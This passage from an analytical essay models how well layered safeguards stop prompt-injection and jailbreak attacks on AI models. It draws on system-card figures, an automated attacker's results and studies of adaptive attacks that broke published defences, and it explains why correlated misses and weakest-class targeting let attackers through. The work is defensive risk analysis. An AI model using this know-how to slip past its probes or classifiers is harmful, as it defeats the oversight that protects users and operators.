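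Franco doesn't report how many intents at least one of these two families broke, and no other source seems to have published the figure. Against Opus 4.8, tree search broke 667 intents and persuasion broke 235. The combined total is therefore between 667 (8.5%), if tree search also broke all 235, and 902 (11.5%), if the two never broke the same intent.

| Model | At least one success, lowest | Under independence | Highest |
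|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 15.7% | 16.4% |

For Fable 5, persuasion succeeded so rarely that its overlap with tree search hardly affects the chance that at least one family succeeds. For Fable 5.1, that chance could be nearly twice its lowest possible value, depending on the overlap. The study's combined rates of 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19% divide all the successes by all the attempts in both families, which gives the average of the two rates. They can't be the chance that at least one family succeeds, because each is lower than the same model's rate for tree search alone.

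Franco's counts for each category narrow the range slightly. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion broke more intents than tree search in the criminal and economic category, 160 compared with 115, and slightly more in two others. Adding up the larger count from each category gives at least 732 broken intents, which raises the lower limit from 8.8% to 9.4%. Both families did well on criminal and economic intents and badly on privacy, but this links their success only weakly. If the families are independent within each category, the estimate drops only from 15.7% to 15.6%. Any strong dependence would have to come from differences between intents in the same category.

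Empty replies may be one source of this link. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the attempts in these two families, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. If a model returns empty replies to particular intents however the attacker words them, both families fail on those intents.

Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against the three models: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The rates for persuasion still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came largely from not replying, which does not explain most of its advantage against persuasion.

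### How the rates moved between versions

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the success rate of tree search in the child-safety category fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Anyone who kept using Fable 5's rates for the new model would have underestimated the risk from persuasion and overestimated the risk from tree search in that category.

How much child safety improved against an attacker who tries both families depends on how many intents both families broke. Of the 747 child-safety intents, tree search broke 76 with Fable 5 and 41 with Fable 5.1, while persuasion broke 1 with Fable 5 and 34 with Fable 5.1. The share broken by at least one family was therefore between 10.2% and 10.3% for Fable 5, and between 5.5% and 10.0% for Fable 5.1. If the families broke mostly the same intents, that share fell by almost half. If their successes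 were independent, it fell only to 9.8%.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the attacking model also changed between the two tests. Franco used Qwen3-32B against Fable 5 and the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1, both modified to remove their refusals. The model that scored prompts during tree search changed too. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success in all families by a similar amount and not made any category safer.

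That argument is only partly convincing. Persuasion depends on a single piece of writing, so a better writer could help persuasion more than tree search, and a worse scorer could make tree search less effective. But the scorer can't explain everything, since tree search's success rate on criminal and economic intents rose from 2.9% to 11.3%. Franco treats the direction of the changes as better supported than their size, which seems right. Running the new attacking model against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

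Chance in training can also change which attacks work, so even a real change needn't mean that Anthropic strengthened the model against one class at the expense of another. Chang and colleagues trained pairs of small models and measured the correlation between how often each prompt broke one model and how often it broke the other, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.984 when the two models shared a pretraining run (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) and differed only in the random order of their later safety training. It fell to 0.811 when the models also came from different pretraining runs on the same data.

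The same one of the 91 templates was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that did not. These models have about a billion parameters, far fewer than any Claude model, and Franco's study doesn't establish whether Fable 5.1 came from a new pretraining run. If it did, its weak points would probably have shifted somewhat even if the safety training hadn't changed.

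## Which attacker the product describes

Multiplying the block rates gives the chance that a defence blocks every attempt by an attacker who tries every class. Many attackers try only one or two classes, and their chance of success depends on whether they know where the defence is weak.

Suppose an attacker can reach an email agent by five routes, each of which counts as a class. The last column gives the share of attackers who choose each route.

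| Class | Block rate per attempt | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 99% | 60% |
| Web pages | 97% | 20% |
| Documents | 95% | 10% |
| Calendar invitations | 90% | 5% |
| Images | 80% | 5% |

If the five block rates are independent, an attacker who tries every route once is blocked on all of them 65.7% of the time, which is the product of the rates. An attacker who has one attempt and knows the agent's weak spot will use an image, and is blocked 80% of the time. An attacker who has one attempt and doesn't know the weak spot is blocked at the average of the five rates, weighted by how likely the attacker is to choose each route, which is 96.8% with the shares in the table.

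The attack success rate is therefore 34.3% for the attacker who tries everything, 20% for the informed attacker and 3.2% for the uninformed one. Only the 34.3% figure depends on the independence assumption, because the other two attackers each try only one class.

The choice of attacker also affects which improvement looks best. Raising the block rate for emails from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.54 percentage points to the weighted average, and raising it for images from 80% to 90% adds 0.50. A company that judged its defences by the attacks in its logs would slightly prefer to work on emails. But the email improvement adds 0.6 points against an attacker who tries everything, while the image improvement adds 8.2. The email improvement adds nothing against the informed attacker.

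Logs also go out of date when attackers change their methods. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud in shops fell after British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not how fast it would happen.

### An attacker with a few tries

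Suppose the attacker can try m of the five classes, once each. An informed attacker picks the m classes with the lowest block rates, so the chance that the defence blocks every attempt is the product of those rates. An uninformed attacker might pick m classes at random.

| Classes tried | Defence holds, m weakest | Defence holds, m at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 84.9% |
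| 3 | 68.4% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 65.7% |

The informed attacker who tries the two weakest classes has a 28% chance of success, compared with 34.3% for trying all five. The uninformed attacker needs four tries to do as well as the informed attacker does with two. So the product is a fair approximation for an informed attacker with only a few tries, as long as a few classes are much weaker than the rest. If attacks in the two weakest classes tend to succeed in the same cases, the attacker may do better to pair the weakest class with a stronger one where attacks succeed in different cases.

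The product isn't the worst case either. If the 80% for images is the share of image attacks blocked, and attempts are independent, an attacker with five attempts should spend them all on images, which leaves the defence a 32.8% chance of blocking all five. If the 80% is instead the confidence that the defence blocks every image attack, a second image would have the same result as the first, so the attacker should try a calendar invitation next.

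### Averages across environments

A benchmark usually reports an average over its own mix of scenarios. For example, Fable 5.1's 1.0% risk within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark combines three environments. Anthropic gives separate rates of 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, where the agent calls other programs directly.

These figures imply that computer use made up about a fifth to a quarter of the benchmark. If it had made up half, the same model would have scored about 2%. The 1.0% describes an attacker whose targets match Gray Swan's selection. An informed attacker who can choose the environment has a 4.1% chance of succeeding, and one who makes 15 attempts in each of the three environments has about a 4.4% chance if the outcomes in the three are independent.

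Whether an attacker can choose among the three environments depends on the victim. A company that uses the model only for coding has no computer-use agent to attack, so 0.3% is the relevant figure. The attacker can choose if the company runs agents in all three environments, each agent can reach what the attacker wants, and the attacker can place text where each agent will read it. An attacker who doesn't mind which company falls victim can also choose, by looking for one with a computer-use agent. Such an attacker can choose between models too. On this benchmark, the strongest model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

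Even an informed attacker can't identify the weakest environment from one benchmark. In the 200-attempt tests with Shade, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded in coding, compared with two of 2,800 in computer use. The tests use different scenarios, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the order of the two environments is reversed from the other benchmark.

The main reason seems to be that Opus 4.8 gave nearly all the valid responses in Shade's coding test, and Shade had practised against earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 also handled roughly half of the coding runs in the benchmark, but there Anthropic found almost no difference between the two models, with attacks succeeding in 0.06% of the runs that went to Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

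Fable 5.2, released in November, still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer such blocks in early testing of its products. That should give attackers fewer chances to reach Opus 4.8, although they may trigger the filter more often than ordinary users.

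### The attacker's effort

A block rate also depends on how hard the attacker works. Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade for coding, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions against the same models in the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts in each. These are the results with extended reasoning and without probes:

| Model | Attempts, older Shade | Scenarios, older Shade | Attempts, stronger Shade | Scenarios, stronger Shade |
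|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5's block rate per attempt fell from 97.32% to 9.07% when a stronger attack tool replaced an older one, with no change to the model. To have the same chance of success as one attempt with the stronger tool, an attacker with the older tool would need to make one attempt in each of 88 independent classes, all as well defended as this one. Someone with limited time may therefore do better to practise one kind of attack than to try many, and the number of classes they try is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

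The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than either Fable model, but it did worst against the stronger one. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through responses from Opus 4.8. None worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests had not triggered the filter, so they may have contained milder attacks.

Anthropic cautions that Gray Swan optimised the stronger attacker on the test scenarios, and regards the result as a stress test under highly permissive conditions rather than an estimate of what real attackers would achieve. That is a good reason not to use 90.93% as the expected attack success rate in a product. Optimising on the test scenarios doesn't explain the rise from 2.68%, though, because the older attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. The difference must come mostly from the longer and more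 varied training.

Academic tests of published defences have found changes just as large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from fixed lists of known attacks or automated methods that didn't account for the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, which changed their attacks based on how each defence responded.

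| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, 76% for MELON |

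MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of attacks from a fixed list. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% when the attacker did. PromptGuard also failed here, although it had stopped nearly every attempt from three known attacks in the comparison by He and colleagues.

Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their results therefore describe an informed attacker who has plenty of computing power and goes straight to the weakest class. They say they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, since the tests differed. In the tests on filters, the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't.

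More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time, with one success by anyone being enough. A defender who faces a crowd needs the 100% figure, but it would greatly overstate the danger from a typical participant.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues report a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. The models in these academic tests are now old, but results from the stronger Shade show that recent models can still look safe against one attacker and fail against another.

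### Letting attackers find the weakest class

If attackers look for the weakest class, the defender could let them find it and then fix it. Böhme and Moore modelled when this makes sense. In their model, a defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a separate defence against each. The defender knows what each defence costs but has only a rough idea of what each threat costs to carry out. The attacker knows the cost of each threat exactly and, in every round, uses the cheapest one the defender has not blocked, provided it is profitable.

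In one example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The example compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the defender is about the attacker's costs.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
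|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender who has only one chance to buy defences and the defender who can wait both block the 11 cheapest threats, after which no attack is profitable. With a little uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys three fewer defences at the start and suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8% because less of the money goes on defences that no attacker would have tested. With a lot of uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys no defences, because any purchase is too likely to block the wrong threat, while the defender who can wait still finds some defence worthwhile.

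Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches may result from a sensible strategy rather than incompetence. They add that the model counts only the defender's own losses, so waiting may be best for the company but still be bad policy if a breach also harms customers or the public.

Waiting to buy a defence saves money only if a breach is cheap enough. Suppose a defence costs $10,000, would completely stop one class of attack, and has a 20% chance of being needed. Waiting costs nothing 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time it costs the breach plus the $10,000. If a breach costs $25,000, the expected cost of waiting is $7,000, which is less than the $10,000 cost of buying now. The two options cost the same when a breach costs $40,000. If a breach costs $1 million, the expected cost of waiting is $202,000.

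The strategy fails if even one breach is unacceptable, because the defender learns which class is weakest only by suffering a breach. A company can replace money stolen through fraud, but it can't take back a secret that someone has published. The strategy also requires the defender to notice the breach and have a fix that works. Neither is certain with language models, and retraining against one kind of attack can leave related attacks open or weaken resistance to others.

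A defender in this position can still apply the model's logic by hiring testers to play the attacker, since their successes reveal weak classes without causing harm. How well this works depends on how closely the testers resemble the real attackers. For example, the older Shade left 13 of Opus 5's 40 coding scenarios unbroken, while the stronger one broke them all. The defender can also remove flaws before release. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adapts Böhme and Moore's model to spending on secure software engineering.

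### When failed attempts expose the attacker

The best objection to the product is that attackers may not get to try every class, because each failure can give them away. Suppose every class has block rate b and attack success rate u = 1 − b, and the defender detects and removes the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. To reach the next class, the attacker must fail and also escape detection, which has probability b(1 − d). The chance of a breach over n independent classes is then

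u × [1 + b(1 − d) + … + (b(1 − d))ⁿ⁻¹] = u × [1 − (b(1 − d))ⁿ] / [1 − b(1 − d)]

With a block rate of 95%, this gives:

| Detection after each failure | 10 classes | 50 classes | Unlimited classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 5% | 32.9% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Detection puts a ceiling on the chance of a breach, which otherwise approaches 100% as the number of classes grows. At a detection rate of 20%, the attacker gains almost nothing from classes beyond the tenth. The ceiling is the chance that the attacker succeeds before being detected. To keep it at 10%, the detection rate must be slightly more than nine times the attack success rate, and to keep it at 1%, slightly more than 99 times.

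Detection also makes it more valuable for the attacker to know which classes are weakest. In the email example with five unequal classes, the order of the attempts doesn't affect the attacker's chance of success if there is no detection. If the defender detects 20% of failures, an attacker who starts with the weakest class succeeds 30.0% of the time, and one who starts with the strongest succeeds 17.8% of the time.

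In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) applies the idea to attackers who must break several defences in turn. Each attempt breaks the current defence with probability p, and a broken defence stays broken for that attacker. Without detection, every attacker would eventually get through, but each attempt is also detected with probability d. When the defender catches an attacker, they use the logs to find which defences have failed and repair them all, for example by resetting passwords and patching software, so the attacker has to start again.

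An attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking one defence, or n(1 − p)/p times for n defences. Lohn takes the chance of staying undetected throughout to be

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

Lohn's worked case has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts to break on average, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Each attacker therefore fails 15 × 19 = 285 times on average, and the chance that all 285 failures go undetected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is then about 4.4%. With 30 defences, it would be about 2 in 100 million.

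These figures are too optimistic, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Lucky attackers have far fewer and are the most likely to escape detection, which is Jensen's inequality again. An exact calculation treats each defence as a race between breaking it and being detected. An attempt breaks the defence 5% of the time, and it fails and leads to detection 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, of the time. The attacker therefore wins each race with probability 5/9.75, or 51.3%, and wins 15 in a row about once in 22,000 tries. Among 100,000 attackers, we would expect four or five to get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

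After the correction, a small number of extra defences can still offset a huge increase in attacks, as Lohn argues, but more are needed than the formula suggests. Each extra defence roughly halves the number of attackers who get through, so 22 defences would bring the chance of a breach below 5%, and one more would roughly cancel out a doubling of the attackers.

Lohn also makes the simplifying assumption that attackers don't share what they learn, which favours the defender. The model leaves out the fact that a repair prompted by one attacker can shut out others, and this omission favours the attackers.

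The model helps most when a breach takes many steps. Sometimes breaking a single defence is enough, as when one hidden instruction can make an agent send out private data. The same 5% rates then give each attacker a 51.3% chance of success, and at least one of ten attackers will almost certainly succeed. An attacker who can return under a new name after detection counts as several attackers.

Attackers can also practise where the victim can't see them. Anthropic's browser test resembles this. Testers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models in 110 browser environments, ten times in each. Without extra safeguards, 29 attempts (2.64%) succeeded in the Fable 5.1 test, across 10 of the environments. In 21 of those successes, an older model was standing in for Fable 5.1, and the other eight were against Fable 5.1 itself. With Anthropic's strongest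 safeguards on, none of the attacks succeeded.

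## Layers of defence and the opposite product

Multiplication works against a defender who has to stop many classes of attack, but it helps one who puts several layers of defence in the way of each attack, because the attack has to get past every layer. An email agent might have a filter that scans incoming mail, a model trained to ignore instructions from strangers, and a check on every message the agent tries to send. Suppose each layer misses one attack in ten, and a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. Of 1,000 malicious emails, about 100 get past the filter, 10 of those also get past the model, and one gets past the final check.

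With m such layers, each missing a fraction f of attacks, the stack as a whole misses fᵐ and blocks 1 − fᵐ. If the system faces n independent classes, and every layer works equally well against all of them, overall defence success is

P = (1 − fᵐ)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 10% per layer, this gives:

| Layers | 5 classes | 50 classes | 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0.5% | practically 0% |
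| 2 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

To find the number of layers that a target T requires, set the stack's miss rate equal to the rate each class is allowed, 1 − T^(1/n), and take logarithms:

m ≥ ln(1 − T^(1/n)) / ln f

Suppose each layer misses 10% of the attacks that reach it. For a 99% target with five classes, attacks from each class can get through at most 0.2% of the time, which takes 2.7 layers, or three in practice. With fifty classes, the limit is 0.02%, which takes 3.7 layers, so four. Ten times as many classes therefore require only one more layer. If each layer instead misses half of the attacks that reach it, five classes need nine layers and fifty need thirteen.

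An attacker with 200 independent attempts in each of 50 classes makes 10,000 attempts. Six layers that each miss 10% of attempts would stop all 10,000 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that every layer covers every class, and it overstates success when one doesn't. Suppose 49 of the 50 classes face four layers, but the other faces only one because it gets around the rest. Overall success drops from 99.5% to 89.6%, and adding a fifth layer for the 49 would raise it only to 90.0%.

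### Lohn's blockade model

Lohn's model in *Defense in Depth*, which counts attackers instead of classes, takes the same form once it includes layers. In what Lohn calls a blockade, each of N attackers faces the same m defences, and each defence fails against an attacker with probability p. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pᵐ)ᴺ

The basic version assumes that all defences are equally strong and fail independently, and that the attackers succeed or fail independently of one another.

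In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, dated May 2026, Lohn uses the model to ask what happens if AI greatly increases the number of attacks. Today's large automated attacks, such as worms, mostly repeat one technique, so a target's defences tend to hold against all the attempts or none. AI might make each attempt different, which would bring the attempts closer to the independence that the model assumes. When L is small, the number of attackers that a set of defences can withstand is roughly

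N ≈ L / pᵐ

The number of attackers that can be withstood at a given chance of a breach grows exponentially with the number of defences. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at 0.1%. By the same formula, keeping it at 0.1% against five million attackers would take only 17 more defences.

Lohn gives every defence the same failure rate and calls this conservative, because a stack with a given average failure rate is weakest when its layers are equal. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%, while layers that miss 1% and 19% together miss 0.19%. Across attack classes, however, uneven block rates weaken the defence, because they lower the product of the rates for a given average.

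Whether to buy a few strong layers or many weak ones depends on their prices. If each halving of the miss rate costs the same, neither option is better value, since three layers at 10% cost as much as one at 0.1%. *Defense in Depth* assumes instead that a layer's price is inversely related to its miss rate, which makes weak layers better value. But that conclusion is fragile because it assumes that the layers fail independently. Lohn relaxes this assumption with a dependence factor, which multiplies the miss rate of every layer after the first. With a factor of 2, an attack that has beaten the earlier layers is twice as likely as an average attack to beat the next one.

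Suppose a defender facing 50 attack classes has a 99% target, so the stack can miss at most 0.02% of attacks in each class. A layer that misses 10% of attacks costs $40,000, and one that misses 40% costs $10,000.

| Type of layer | Layers needed if independent | Cost | Layers needed with a factor of 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% | 4 | $160,000 | 5 | $200,000 |
| Misses 40% | 10 | $100,000 | 36 | $360,000 |

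The weak layers are cheaper if they are independent but much more expensive if they aren't, because with the dependence factor, each weak layer after the first misses 80% of the attacks that reach it.

Lohn also points out that dependence between attackers helps the defender. Hackers form close communities and share methods, so a defence that stops one is likely to stop others. The 2026 paper deliberately excludes this advantage to examine a world of inventive, independent attackers.

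### Stages of an intrusion

Breaking into a company's network usually takes several steps, such as getting into one computer, then gaining wider access, then copying the data. Failing at any step ends the intrusion, so the intruder's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, as it is with layers.

Lohn's detection model also has a version for this case that is based on time instead of attempts. If detections occur at a rate λ and each defence takes a time τ to break, the intruder stays undetected at one defence with probability e^(−λτ), and at m defences in a row with probability e^(−λτm). When τ equals the average time to a detection, 1/λ, the intruder has a 37% chance of staying undetected at each defence and about a two-in-a-billion chance of staying undetected at 20 in a row.

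Stages protect less than layers if the intruder can choose a new technique at each stage. Suppose an intrusion has three stages, with ten techniques available at each, and the defender blocks every technique 95% of the time. If all outcomes are independent, at least one technique works at a given stage 40.1% of the time, so the intruder passes all three stages 6.5% of the time. If ten classes of attack instead each face three layers, and each layer misses 5% of attacks, at least one class gets through only 0.12% of the time.

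Both defences use three barriers and the same 5% rate, but the intruder's chance is about 50 times higher in the staged case. An intruder who has passed one stage keeps that progress while trying other techniques at the next, and can combine the techniques in 1,000 ways. In the layered case, an attack that passes the first two layers and fails at the third gains nothing. A defender who wants stages to work like layers has to make a failed intruder start again from the first stage.

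### Two safeguards for browser agents

In addition to the model's own training, Anthropic protects its browser agents with the probes on incoming content and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous outgoing actions. It calls the combination "auto mode". Its July system card for Claude Opus 5 says the two are arranged so that "the two layers fail independently". According to Anthropic, an attack has to defeat both.

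Testers made ten attempts at prompt injection in each of 129 browser environments. These are the July results for models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | With both | Environments broken, no safeguards | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
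| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The reduction for Opus 4.8 is enormous. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without the safeguards and one succeeded with them, so the pair let through roughly 0.25% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the two safeguards are independent and equally good, each misses 5%. But the same combined figure could arise in other ways:

| Probes miss | Classifier misses | How the misses overlap | Both miss |
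|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | As under independence | 0.25% |
| 100% | 0.25% | The probes do nothing | 0.25% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | Always the same attacks | 0.25% |
| 20% | 20% | Mostly different attacks | 0.25% |

A combined figure can't distinguish between these cases. To test independence, Anthropic would have to run each safeguard alone and both together on the same attacks, and compare the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates. It has published no browser results for either safeguard alone. The missing results also matter in practice, because Claude Cowork, the product in these tests, always runs the probes. The benefit of switching on auto mode is therefore the difference between the probes alone and both safeguards, not the fall from 31.5% to 0.08%.

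The probes and the classifier work "independently" in the sense that they act at different points, so an attack has to get past each of them separately. But the design doesn't guarantee that their failures are statistically independent. A hidden instruction that reads like a colleague's routine request and leads to a routine-looking action might be hard for both safeguards to recognise.

Opus 5's perfect score gives less information about the safeguards than Opus 4.8's single failure, because only about 48 attempts worked against Opus 5 without safeguards. A pair of safeguards that missed 2% of such attacks, eight times the rate for Opus 4.8, would still have blocked all of them nearly 40% of the time.

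In Anthropic's September browser test, 6.04% of attack attempts against Fable 5 succeeded without safeguards. With both safeguards on, 0.09% succeeded, which was again a single attempt. No attack got past both safeguards for the other three models. Anthropic does not report trying to adapt the attacks to the safeguards. An attacker who could practise against the model and both safeguards together would probably succeed more often, as Nasr and colleagues did when they adapted their attacks to individual filters.

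### Layers that miss the same attacks

Reliability engineers learned not to assume that layers of protection fail independently. To protect systems against software faults, they had separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that two versions that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recall that experiments found strongly correlated failures. Using several versions still made systems much more reliable on average than using one, but far less reliable than if the versions had failed independently.

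They apply the same mathematics to pairs of intrusion detectors. Let θA(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and θB(x) the same for detector B. Even if the two detectors fail independently on each particular attack, they don't usually do so on the next attack to arrive, because nobody knows which attack it will be. Averaging over the possible attacks gives

P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

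where QA and QB are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss. In some of the software experiments it was far larger than the product.

For example, suppose 80% of attacks are obvious and 20% are well disguised. If each layer misses 2% of the obvious attacks and 42% of the disguised ones, its average miss rate is 10%.

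| Layers | Misses if independent | Actual misses | Misses of disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Four layers miss about 60 times as many attacks as multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. To bring 50 such classes up to a 99% target, the defender would need eight layers instead of four. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that attackers keep sending the same mixture. The last column applies to an attacker who sends only disguised attacks. Jensen's inequality is at work again, but here it hurts the defender, because differences between attacks make several layers fail together. Shared causes across classes help the defender, since classes that fail together give the attacker fewer separate chances.

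Measurements of security products support this. In a brief for the testing company NSS Labs, Frei (2013) compared how well several protection technologies blocked exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. Significantly more exploits got past multiple layers than predicted by models that assumed no correlation between the layers' failures. The products are long out of date, but the measurements are a useful precedent because the industry was already selling layered security.

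For AI safeguards, the best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's September tests with and without probes. The fraction of otherwise successful attempts that got past the probes varied by model, so the share of attacks that probes miss depends on the rest of the stack. The coding results below are for the stronger version of the automated attacker Shade.

| Test and model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
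|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Coding, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Coding, Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Computer use, Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 77% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 65% |

Multiplying the probes' miss rate from Opus 5 by Sonnet 5's attack success rate gives a predicted success rate of 3.9% for coding attacks on Sonnet 5 with probes on. The measured rate is four times higher.

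One possible explanation is the correlation Littlewood and Strigini describe. Sonnet 5 is the hardest of the four models to fool in coding, so the attacks that do fool it may be unusually well disguised, and the probes may miss them for the same reason. But Sonnet 5 is easier to fool without extended reasoning, and in that setting the probes did even worse: 93% of the successful attacks still got through. That suggests the probes work less well with this model against this attacker. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Either way, a layer's miss rate can depend heavily on the other layers and on the attacks, so a defender can't measure it once and use that number in every calculation.

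The probes also helped little against a persistent attacker. They cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but Shade had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots and argues that their failure rates multiply. The theoretical analysis, which allows for correlation between layers, suggests that layering could make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer than they would be with a single layer. In a simulation, four of the layers together detected 72.9% of attacks and missed 27.1%. Four equal, independent layers would produce that result if each missed 72%, in which case the stack would let through a little over a third as many attacks as one layer. The layers may instead be individually better than that but catch mostly the same attacks. The combined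 figure can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither supports a tenfold improvement from these four layers. The stack detected only 47.0% of attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, compared with 70.0% in scenarios Patil wrote.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making layers fail on different attacks. Designers can keep the layers separate, so that one fault doesn't affect more than one of them. They can deliberately build the layers differently, or they can choose each layer to be strong against the attacks that the others tend to miss. Layers chosen in this last way can miss fewer attacks together than independent layers would. Suppose attacks come in two equally common kinds, and one layer misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second, while another layer does the reverse. Each misses 10% on average. If they are independent within each kind, together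 they miss 0.19% of attacks, compared with 1% for two layers that each miss 10% independently.

The two best detectors are therefore not always the best pair. To choose a pair, a defender needs miss rates for each kind of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that testers often publish only averages. With separate rates, the defender can at least calculate an upper limit on the pair's overall miss rate. For each kind of attack, the pair can't miss more than the better of the two detectors does, so the limit is the average of those lower rates.

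A comparison of defences by He and colleagues gives attack success rates for each of five kinds of attack. The average rate was 10.3% with PromptGuard, a filter, and 1.7% with CaMeL, which isolates untrusted content. Taking the lower rate for each kind gives an average of 1.2%. As long as neither defence interferes with the other, the two together should do at least that well, whether or not their failures are independent.

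### When one safeguard weakens another

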